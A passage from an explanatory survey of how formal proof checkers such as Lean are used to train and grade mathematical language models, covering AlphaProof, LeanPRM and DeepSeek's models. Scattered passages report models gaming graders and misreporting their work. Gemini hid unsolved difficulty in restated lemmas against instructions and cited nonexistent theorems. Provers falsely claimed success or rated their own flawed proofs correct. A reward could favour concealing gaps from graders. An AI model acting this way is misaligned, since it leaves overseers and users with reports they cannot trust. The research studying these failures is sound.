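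With a stronger model, filtering alone did not help. In *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had two versions of GPT-4o solve machine-written problems, translated the solutions into Lean to be checked, and used the results to train Llama 3.1 8B. The model scored 82.4% on GSM8K before this training, 81.6% after fine-tuning on the verified solutions, and 80.9% after fine-tuning on the rejected ones instead.

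The score rose only when Leang and colleagues added a second stage, called preference optimisation. It used pairs of solutions to the same problem, one that Lean had verified and one that it had rejected. Training on these pairs raises the probability of the verified solution relative to the rejected one, so the rejected solutions became useful as examples of what to avoid. The final score was 83.8%, a gain of about 18 problems out of 1,319.

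Leang and colleagues did not train a model on pairs chosen by another judge, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from Lean. They did compare the judges on 54 solutions that people had marked. The method using Lean accepted 5 wrong solutions, while OpenAI's general model o1-mini accepted 12. This suggests that Lean produces fewer mislabeled pairs, though accepting 5 wrong solutions in such a small sample is a lot for a method built on a proof assistant. The translations may have repaired or missed errors in the prose.

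Lean can also supply the problems. In *Synthetic Proofs with Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Obozov, Diskin and colleagues (2025) start from a theorem with a known proof and move step by step to related statements, with hints from Lean, until they reach a harder one. A language model then writes a prose proof. A short program tests the statement on random inputs, which replaces a full check in Lean. For a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + ac + bc, for instance, the program tries many values of a, b and c. This can expose a false statement, but it doesn't catch a bad proof of a true one.

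They trained three small Qwen-2.5 models to prefer these proofs to flawed ones, some of which a model had spoiled on purpose. The share of miniF2F problems solved in prose, as judged by another language model, rose from 14% to 22% for the smallest model and from 47% to 53% for the largest. They did not include a control group with problems from a textbook or from a language model working without Lean. The gain could therefore come from the preference training alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about Lean's effect.

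*Chain-of-Reasoning* (2025) gets prose out of Lean more literally, by prompting a model to retell an existing Lean proof for readers who don't know Lean. The retelling starts from a complete argument, but somebody still has to check that it is faithful to the proof.

### Graders that learn from formal proofs

A filter accepts or rejects a whole solution. A *process reward model*, or step grader, takes a problem and a solution divided into steps, and estimates the probability that each step is correct. Training one requires many labeled steps, but people label slowly and often disagree. The usual automatic method has a model continue the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right final answer. This takes a lot of compute, gives noisy labels, and can't be used for proofs because it needs a final answer to check.

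In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) get the labels from formal tools instead. In one example, a model is given A → B, B → C and A, and must decide whether C follows. It answers yes, with a two-step argument. For each step, a logic program called Z3 looks for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

| Step in the solution | Case that would refute it | Does one exist? | Label |
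| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A → B and A, so B | A → B and A true, B false | no | correct |
| B and A → B, so C | B and A → B true, C false | yes | wrong |

The second step cites A → B when it should cite B → C. Its conclusion is true and the final answer is right, so a reward based only on the final answer would give this solution full marks.

Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 reasoning steps, half of them wrong. Of these steps, 20,000 came from formal logic problems in FLD×2, a corpus by Morishita and colleagues, and the rest came from Isabelle proofs about school word problems, which Isabelle checked. They fine-tuned two models on these labels to grade steps, then tested them on prose solutions in which people had marked the errors. They measured how often a model scored a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for guessing. This rose from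 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

This is the clearest case of transfer from formal text to prose, because the graders trained only on formal steps. It does not yet establish the usefulness claim. The untrained models had never practised grading, so some of the improvement may come from learning the task itself, which 40,000 labelled prose steps would also have taught them. Kamoi and colleagues compare their graders with ones that other groups had trained on prose mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle that were new to all the graders, the formally trained ones chose the best solutions on average, but the training sets differed in too many ways to tell why.

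The practical benefit in mathematics was also smaller than one would expect from the grading scores. When the graders chose the best of seven solutions, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen. Formal training also made the graders pedantic. For example, the Llama grader marked a step down for rounding 5.444… to 5.44, although this didn't affect the answer.

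One possible reason grading transfers more easily than proving is that, as Kamoi and colleagues point out, a grader's output is always "correct" or "incorrect", whether the steps are in Isabelle or in English. A model that learns to write symbolic proofs has to change the way it writes. Morishita and colleagues had to put their deductions into English and protect the model's original weights before training on those deductions worked well. This fits the results on imitation, where the damage came from changes in what the model writes.

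### Using Lean to label prose steps

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a grader directly on prose and used Lean only to produce the labels. They had Anthropic's Claude models prove theorems in numbered prose steps, each paired with a piece of Lean code. The researchers wanted to keep Claude's mistakes, so they didn't show it Lean's responses, which it would have used to fix them.

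When Lean rejects a piece of code, the matching prose step and every later step count as wrong. But many rejections have nothing to do with the mathematics, so in a second call, a model reads the error message. It tries once to repair the code if only the syntax is wrong, and otherwise classifies the error. The researchers discarded failures they attributed to the formalisation, which left 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps.

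Step 5 of one six-step proof in the collection contains the unjustified claim that conjugation by y leaves x unchanged (yxy⁻¹ = x). Steps 1 to 4 are labelled correct, and steps 5 and 6 wrong. The reward for a grader in training is 0.7 × (share of correct steps it identifies) × (share of wrong steps it identifies), plus 0.3 if its verdict on the whole proof is right. If it marks only step 6 as wrong, its reward is 0.7 × 1 × ½ + 0.3 = 0.65. If it marks every step as correct, its reward is 0.

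Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on different data, giving each copy the same number of updates. PRM800K, in the table, contains about 800,000 labels that people gave to individual reasoning steps.

| Training | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | IMO-GradingBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
| solving problems, with a final-answer reward | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 52.4 |
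| grading, with human labels (PRM800K) | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| grading, with labels from Lean | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |

The first benchmark comes from the same process as the training data, so the other three matter more. Training on the labels from Lean worked better on Hard2Verify and on IMO-GradingBench, which contains proofs of olympiad problems, while training on the human labels worked better on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. Learning to solve problems did not make the model a better grader.

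Extra training can't explain the advantage on proofs, since the number of updates was equal. But the datasets differ in content as well as in how they were labelled, because PRM800K contains short solutions with a final answer and the new collection contains proofs. The grader may have improved because it was trained on proofs, regardless of where the labels came from. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train on the same proofs with labels from a language model, which is the control that would show whether the source of the labels mattered.

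The labels are also less certain than Lean's involvement suggests. Claude Opus 5 re-examined steps from the two largest classes of mathematical error without seeing the labels and judged 13 of 30 sound in each class. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, these are mostly correct steps whose Lean code failed for formal reasons. If so, a substantial share of the "wrong" labels are attached to correct steps, and training on them penalizes good mathematics. The labels for correct proofs were much more reliable in a separate check, which disputed one of 52.

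The trained grader was only slightly useful for picking proofs. Given 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, it chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the grader trained on human labels. Large commercial models are far better graders even without this training. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4 on IMO-GradingBench, 19 points more than the small model trained with Lean. Labels from Lean might also improve a model that strong, but a small model's gains are poor evidence that they would.

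Neither Kamoi and colleagues nor Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used their grader as the reward for training a prose solver. DeepSeek has trained a prover against a learned grader, but that grader learned from human judgements of proofs. A grader trained with Lean would be worth trying as the reward, because the most common fault in the *LeanPRM* data is an unjustified assumption. Minerva's inequality proof had a gap of this kind.

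## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning inside Lean

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, learned directly from Lean's checks of its proofs, whereas the grader in *LeanPRM* learned from Lean indirectly, through labels attached to prose. AlphaProof also trained on a far larger scale. In July 2024 it was the core of the first AI system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which about 600 of the world's best school mathematicians attempt six problems. Its design is close to the loop Szegedy proposed in 2020, in which a translator supplies formal problems and a prover learns by solving them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in detail.

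### From ordinary text to Lean

The part of AlphaProof that learns is a neural network with 3 billion weights, which is small for a language model. It receives a proof state as text, produces a few tactics to try, and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs.

The developers pretrained AlphaProof's network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, repeating the data roughly 50 times. They removed all Lean code to keep out formal proofs of the test problems. They call the general knowledge from this stage an "essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller supply of formal proofs.

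The network then learned Lean from about 300,000 examples taken from Mathlib's human-written proofs. Each example pairs a proof state with the tactic that a person used there, so the examples include the goals and assumptions that a raw Lean file leaves out. In the proof about even numbers, one example would pair the tactic `exists k + m` with the state after both assumptions have been unpacked, where the goal is `IsEven (a + b)`. The tactics came to only 5 million tokens. This stage took about 10 TPU days (a TPU day is one day of computation on a TPU, a Google AI chip), compared with 80,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

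### Eighty million problems

Reinforcement learning requires many problems, and people had written far too few in Lean. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, to translate problems from prose into Lean. Lean experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and explained their reasoning for some 50 of them. Gemini imitated those explanations to write reasoning for the other translations, and this process produced about 7,000 training examples.

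AlphaProof then helped to train the translator. The translator was given problems that already had a trusted Lean version, and AlphaProof used a small computing budget to try to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the trusted one. Successful translations were added to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples. Wu and colleagues had left out this part of Szegedy's loop, since their translator never changed. The small budget probably matters for the same reason that BEq+ allows only simple tactics.

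Lean experts judged the final translator correct in 60% of its attempts to translate 50 IMO problems and 64% of its attempts to translate 50 Putnam problems. It did much better on algebra than on combinatorics (81% and 33% on the IMO problems). The researchers ran successive versions of the translator on about a million prose problems and collected some 80 million Lean statements. If a problem asked for an answer, as in "find all n such that…", they put a plausible answer into the statement. The translation took about 100,000 TPU days, more than the reinforcement learning.

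Many of the 80 million statements must be unfaithful, but, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, they can still serve as practice. AlphaProof can learn from the false ones too, because each attempt is randomly set to either prove or disprove the statement. In the example of Szegedy's loop, one mistranslation was `IsEven a → IsEven (a + b)`, which is false and which his scheme would throw away. AlphaProof can disprove it with a = 2 and b = 1, and the disproof becomes training data.

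A program called the matchmaker chooses which statement to attempt next. It favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof has solved in only some of its recent attempts. Hubert and colleagues cut a statement's weight to a tenth of normal if AlphaProof kept failing to solve it, and to a thousandth after AlphaProof had proved it twelve times in a row. AlphaProof never returns to a statement it has disproved. The matchmaker directs effort towards problems at the edge of what AlphaProof can do, which is a rough substitute for the opponent that a prover lacks.

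### The search and the reward

AlphaProof looks for a proof by growing a tree of proof states. At each new state, the network suggests six tactics, Lean runs them, and the system discards those that fail. Every tactic that works leads to another state, from which the search can continue. To decide which branch to follow, the system picks the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c · p · √N / (n + 1)

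N is the number of times the search has passed through the state, and n is the number of times it has tried this tactic there. The second term is so large for tactics the search has rarely tried, and c sets that term's weight. Q is 0.99 raised to the power T − 1, where T is the estimated number of tactics left in the proof. A branch that seems to need 5 more tactics has a Q of 0.96, and one that seems to need 50 has a Q of 0.61.

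The last quantity, p, is the 200th root of the probability the network gave to the tactic. Taking the root turns 0.5 into 0.997 and 0.001 into 0.966, so differences in probability among the six suggested tactics hardly matter. The network influences the search mainly through which tactics it suggests and its estimate of how long the rest of the proof will be.

Suppose the search on the even-number theorem tries `exists k * m` instead of `exists k + m`. Lean accepts the tactic, but the new goal is a + b = 2(km), which is generally false. The system isn't told this, but as it fails to find a proof below that state, its estimates there get worse and the other branch starts to look better.

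Some tactics split a goal into several parts that all need proofs. The search then prioritizes the part that looks hardest. This makes sense because proofs of the easy parts are useless if the search can't prove the hard one.

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, which favours short proofs. In the five-tactic proof about even numbers, the total remaining reward is −5 at the start and −1 before the last tactic. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts. If one part takes 3 tactics and the other 7, the total remaining reward is −7, not −10, so AlphaProof does better to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

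This reward trains only the estimate of remaining length. The network learns to choose tactics by predicting the ones in its own successful proofs and disproofs, much as it predicted text in pretraining. The system discards failed attempts.

AlphaProof trained on human proofs throughout, unlike AlphaZero, the game-playing program that inspired it, which learned without human examples. One training example in ten came from Mathlib. Training ran for a million updates of 4,096 examples each, so each Mathlib pair must have come up well over a thousand times on average.

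### Training on variants of one problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further on that one problem, which its developers call *test-time reinforcement learning*. This changes the network's weights, so it involves more than running Lean repeatedly with a fixed model.

The second problem of the 2020 Olympiad, for example, takes four numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that sum to 1 and asks for a proof that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1. An easier variant would make the same claim about two numbers, (a + 2b)aᵃbᵇ < 1 with a + b = 1. Other variants might generalise the problem, drop an assumption or state a lemma that could help prove the original.

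Gemini writes most of the variants, guided by 791 examples that each pair a problem with a variant, and a simpler program adds others by systematically changing the assumptions and goals. Promising variants become starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of Lean statements related to one target. A copy of AlphaProof then repeats the same cycle of search and learning on these statements, retrying the target from time to time, until it proves the target or the budget runs out.

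This also eases Szegedy's worry about where a prover's problems would come from. By the end of its main training, AlphaProof had proved or disproved most of its 80 million statements. Variants of a target problem supply new ones, and nobody has to define what makes a theorem interesting, because a variant only has to help with the target.

### What each part contributed

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on a corrected version of miniF2F, 258 non-geometry problems from past IMOs, and 189 PutnamBench problems kept out of training. The computing budgets in the table are averages per problem.

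| Method | Budget | miniF2F | Old IMO problems | PutnamBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Lean prover from 2025, had solved 5.3% of the same PutnamBench problems.

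The main reinforcement learning improved the network in a way that extra search could not replace. During this training, scores on all three benchmarks rose steadily from the level of the model that had only imitated Mathlib. With just 300 rounds of search per problem, the final network solved about 30% of the old IMO problems, which earlier versions could not match even with far more search.

The benefit of training on variants is harder to judge, because that training also used far more computing power. Increasing search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, added 10.5 points on the IMO problems, or about four points for every tenfold increase. If that rate had held, search would have reached about 56% with 500 TPU days, close to the 58.3% from training on variants. On PutnamBench, the same calculation gives about 53%, compared with 56.1% from training on variants. Search with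 a fixed network probably levels off before 500 TPU days, since the network keeps generating similar tactics, but the table has no result for search with that much computing power. Hubert and colleagues did find that the number and quality of the variants affect the results.

The published tests don't include a version without the pretraining on ordinary text and code, or one that learned only from faithful translations. The second might help explain AlphaProof's weakness in combinatorics. Even with 500 TPU days per problem, it solved 20.3% of the IMO problems in that subject, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. Combinatorics was also the translator's worst subject. The two weaknesses may have a common cause, since combinatorics problems are awkward both to state and to prove in Lean. Or mistranslation may have left AlphaProof with too few realistic combinatorics problems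 to practise on.

### The 2024 Olympiad

Old competition problems are an imperfect test because the pretraining text may contain prose solutions to them. The 2024 Olympiad problems did not have this flaw, because the developers stopped the main training and fixed all settings before the problems came out.

People translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. The judges had agreed to this beforehand because they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the problems once they were stated. Lean experts failed to produce a Lean version of problem 5 on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator succeeded on problems 1, 2 and 6, the same ones AlphaProof solved, so human translation may not have been essential to the result.

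Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs, generated 500 candidate answers for each of these four, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof then tried to refute each candidate for up to ten minutes.

| Problem | Subject | Wrong answers refuted | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | algebra | 99% | AlphaProof proved it |
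| 2 | number theory | 98% | AlphaProof proved it |
| 3 | combinatorics | | unsolved |
| 4 | geometry | | AlphaGeometry 2 proved it |
| 5 | combinatorics | | unsolved |
| 6 | algebra | 7% | AlphaProof proved it |

Each of AlphaProof's three proofs took two to three days of training on variants, while human contestants have nine hours for all six problems. Problem 6 was the hardest of the year, and only five contestants solved it.

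Mathlib lacked much of the geometry that Olympiad problems use, so a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled problem 4. It combines a language model with a fast program for geometric deduction. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the system found a proof within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement.

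The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave each of the four solutions full points, for a total of 28 out of 42. This was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Without AlphaGeometry 2, the score would have been 21.

### A reward that cannot be fooled

The best argument for formal training from this work is that Lean remains equally strict throughout a long training run. A model that learns from its own successes also learns from any mistakes its grader accepts. If a learned grader accepts a certain kind of gap, the model trains on proofs with that gap and produces more of them, so over a million updates a rare fault can become common. Lean's consistent strictness let AlphaProof learn from enormous numbers of its own proofs, on problems for which nobody had given it a solution, without anyone reading its work.

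*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Google DeepMind project in which Gemini tried to prove open problems in Lean. Gemini could temporarily leave gaps in a proof by marking them with the word `sorry`. In many failed attempts, it put the entire difficulty into one unproved lemma that merely restated the problem, even when its instructions forbade this. It also justified some gaps by citing supposedly established results that don't exist. Lean marks such a proof as unfinished, whereas a grader reading prose might well accept a confident citation of a theorem it can't look up.

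The protection still depends on careful engineering. AlphaProof's training software uses private placeholder axioms to handle half-finished proofs, and an agent that found how to exploit one could prove anything. The developers therefore ran every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and confirmed that it relied only on Lean's three usual axioms.

Nor does the protection extend to the statement, which is presumably why experts translated the Olympiad problems.

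### How much of the reasoning came from formal training

AlphaProof relied on ordinary text at nearly every stage. The network learned mathematics from it before training on any Lean, and the training set was built from a million problems written in prose. Gemini, a general model, translated those problems into Lean, wrote most of the variants and guessed the Olympiad answers. AlphaProof therefore does not show that formal material is enough on its own, and it gives little support to the claim that formal material is necessary. That claim would require prose methods to fail where AlphaProof succeeded, but a year later Google reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad with a model that worked in prose.

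The usefulness claim remains open because the developers tested the trained network only in Lean. They built it to read proof states and return short tactics, so we can't tell from its scores whether it would also have become better at following or writing prose arguments. They also had no comparison system trained on prose problems with the same 180,000 TPU days of compute.

AlphaProof's proof of the 2020 problem with four numbers suggests what might carry over from Lean to ordinary mathematics. It first applies a standard inequality between averages to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². A person writing in prose would do the same, and then probably multiply out (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) and compare the result with (a + b + c + d)³, which equals 1. AlphaProof instead calls `nlinarith`, a tactic that automatically tries to combine known inequalities, and gives it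 a few hints, such as formulas for (a − b)³ and (1 − a)³. Choosing the first inequality is a mathematical idea that would be useful anywhere. Knowing which hints make `nlinarith` succeed is also a skill, but it has no obvious use outside Lean.

### From prover to tool

Google DeepMind has since made AlphaProof part of a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus. In October, ABC Color's *AlphaProof Nexus* (2026) reported the system's publication in the journal *Science*. Agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro plan a proof, write an outline in Lean with gaps, and can call AlphaProof to fill them. In one attempt at a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, AlphaProof proved three of four subgoals. Gemini broke the fourth into smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof then proved them all. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that the agents share a record of AlphaProof's results, so they needn't repeat a search another has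 already made.

Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the full system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

The AlphaProof name now also covers software verification. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that agents called AlphaProof Code had written more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core encryption of the messaging app Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the figure at about 6.5 million lines and notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library. Lean is valuable here because it checks the finished work.

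Tsoukalas and colleagues also used Nexus to test how much AlphaProof still adds. They gave the nine Erdős problems that the full system had solved to a basic agent without AlphaProof, in which Gemini wrote Lean and corrected it from the error messages. The basic agent solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. This is more impressive because the choice of problems favoured the full system. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specially trained provers towards general models that use Lean. But Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been trained on a good deal of Lean, so the result is stronger evidence against the need for a separate formal specialist than against the need for formal training.

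## DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeekMath-V2: reinforcement learning on prose

In 2025 DeepSeek released two models trained in mathematics by reinforcement learning without a proof assistant. DeepSeek-R1, released in January, was rewarded in mathematics for correct final answers. DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November, was rewarded using a trained grader that scores whole proofs written in prose. DeepSeek described how it trained both models in unusual detail, and together they are the strongest openly documented evidence for training on prose.

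### GRPO

DeepSeek trained both models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the first DeepSeekMath model. A correct answer should get little credit if the model always solves the problem and a lot if it almost never does, so training needs an estimate of how well the model usually scores on that problem. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict this score. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same problem.

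Suppose the model writes G attempts with rewards r₁, …, r_G. Each attempt then has an *advantage*, which is its reward measured against the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If one of four attempts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43 = −0.58. Training then changes the weights to increase

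(1/G) Σᵢ [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ ]

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model gives to attempt i, divided by the probability before the update. The sum increases when the correct attempt becomes more likely or the wrong ones become less likely. The clip limits how much one update can change the model. With ε = 0.2, raising the correct attempt's probability by more than 20% does not increase the sum any further. The last term, Dᵢ, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

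A rare success counts for much more than a common one. If one of 16 attempts is correct, its advantage is 3.87, but if 15 are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of only 0.26. If all the attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In the basic version, all the tokens of an attempt share one advantage, so when an attempt reaches the right answer despite a false step, training makes that step more likely too.

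### DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had only been pretrained, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. In mathematics, an attempt earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. A separate reward encouraged the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer. The 26,000 mathematics questions ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, and each had a number, an expression or an equation as its answer. Guo and colleagues left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

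On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Majority voting over 16 attempts raised its accuracy to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score.

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the developers had people and language models tidy up several thousand of these solutions, then trained the base model to imitate the results. This model scored 59.0% on AIME. A round of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%.

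During training, R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to stop, write "wait" and go back over earlier steps. It hadn't been fine-tuned on examples of this, but it had probably seen them in pretraining. Asperti and colleagues note that web conversations and tutorials are full of phrases like "hold on a second" just before somebody rethinks a problem. On this account, the model picked up the habit from prose and used it more often because it was rewarded. Guo and colleagues likewise credit the mathematics and code in the pretraining text with giving the model plausible attempts to choose from. They add that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned some of its habits from those models, whose training is not public.

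Lean had no part in the reward, and the pretraining text probably contained only a little Lean, though it included a lot of other program code. Training also included some exact checking outside mathematics, since software ran the model's answers to 17,000 programming problems against test cases. R1 is therefore good evidence that a model can become very strong at problems with a numerical answer without formal proofs, but weaker evidence that prose mathematics alone was enough.

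DeepSeek's 2024 model had learned from a trained reward model. Guo and colleagues did not use one for reasoning problems because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs. Comparing answers avoids this problem but does not check the reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this encourages models to guess an answer and then confirm it, since guessing always has a better expected reward than giving up, and a lucky search gets the same reward as a derivation. Nobody has yet tested this conjecture with a controlled training run.

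### Strong answers, weak proofs

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested how far good answers went with good proofs. They used the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which admits students who did well in contests such as the AIME and requires a full proof for every problem. Eleven models tried each problem four times. Experts marked the proofs out of 7, with two markers per problem, so that a perfect paper was worth 42 points. The researchers also had other models mark the same proofs, with a marking scheme and a correct solution to refer to. These are the average totals for five of the models:

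| Model that wrote the proofs | Marked by experts | Marked by o4-mini | Marked by o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The original R1, which got about 80% on the AIME, scored less than 5% here. Seven of the eleven models did no better, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The updated R1 scored much higher, but DeepSeek released it after the problems were public, so its training data may have included solutions.

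Part of the collapse is due to harder problems, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of asking for proofs. But some of the mistakes suggest that the reward contributed. One problem asks for which k the expression (1/(n+1)) Σᵢ C(n, i)ᵏ is a whole number for every positive n, where C(n, i) is a binomial coefficient. The answer is all even k. The model QwQ correctly worked out that every even k has the property, but then gave 2 as its final answer, in the box that models learn to put around answers during training. Other models checked a few small cases and asserted without proof that the pattern always held, which can still produce the right answer. Nearly all the models also claimed to have solved the problems, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

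GRPO is only a rule for turning rewards into changes in a model's weights, and it works with any reward. Petrov and colleagues suggest that methods like GRPO may be insufficient for rigorous work, but DeepSeek later used it to train a model that writes good proofs.

### How later models did

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe MathArena, a platform that tests models on new mathematics. By autumn 2026 they had retired its whole-proof contests, including the 2026 USAMO, because scores were too close to the maximum to be useful and models might have seen the problems.

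The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) awards 7 points for a complete proof of a 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problem and none if any essential step is missing. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, while weaker models working as agents did not solve Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs. A different leading model audited each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the audits.

Models also claim fewer false proofs than they used to. MathArena tests this by asking them to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so graders don't have to find the error. In August 2026, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed a proof. Of these, 77 identified the statement as false and the other 91 reported being unable to prove it. The best open model at the time, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still claimed some false proofs and scored lower than a model that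 always declined to answer would have.

These results show that models have largely overcome the weakness Petrov and colleagues found, but they don't show how. We need a model with a published training method before we can connect better proofs to training on prose.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: training a grader

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to reward whole proofs. They collected 17,503 proof problems from a website for competition mathematics and had an existing DeepSeek model write candidate proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs:

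- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound logic but small errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap.

Minerva's proof of the inequality would probably get 0.5, because its last step doesn't mention that a and b are different. Under the marking rules, a proof also can't get full marks if it cites a result from a paper without proving it.

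The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score. It has no reference solution. During training, if it follows the required format, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the expert's. If the expert gave a proof 0.5 and the grader gives it 1, the reward is 0.5.

The grader could earn the full reward for giving Minerva's proof 0.5 even if it based that score on an arithmetic mistake that isn't there. A prover that relied on such a report would fix the wrong thing. So the experts also scored a set of the grader's reports, and DeepSeek trained a second grader on those scores to judge whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score, so a correct score based on invented faults earns nothing.

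After this change, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the second grader measured that quality, and the first grader had been trained to score well on its evaluations, so the real improvement may be smaller.

### Rewarding an honest verdict

Shao and colleagues noticed that a prover asked to check its own work tended to declare it correct, even when the separate grader easily found faults. They therefore required the prover to follow each proof with a report on it, in the grader's format, and rewarded both:

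reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × (quality of the report)

Now s′ is the score the prover gives its own proof and s is the grader's score. If the report gets full marks for quality, the possible rewards include these:

| Grader's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
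| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover gets a higher reward for admitting that its proof failed than for claiming that it succeeded, but a correct proof still gets a much higher reward than an admitted failure. The prover's best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as possible before answering. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't create this incentive, because a confident wrong answer and an admission of failure both get zero.

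The formula rewards honesty only about faults that the grader can detect. Suppose the grader misses a gap in a proof and gives it a score of 1. The prover earns 1.00 if it claims the proof is complete, but 0.76 if it points out the gap and gives itself 0. The reward therefore favours hiding known gaps in proofs that exceed the grader's ability.

### Labelling hard proofs automatically

As the prover improves, its mistakes become subtler and the grader needs new training examples. Paying experts to label them all would be slow, so DeepSeek replaced most of their work with computation:

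1. The grader writes many independent reports on each new proof.
2. For every report that claims a fault, the second grader gives several opinions, and the report stands if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score stand, the proof receives that score.
4. If no report has a confirmed fault, the proof receives a 1.
5. Anything in between goes to experts or is thrown away.

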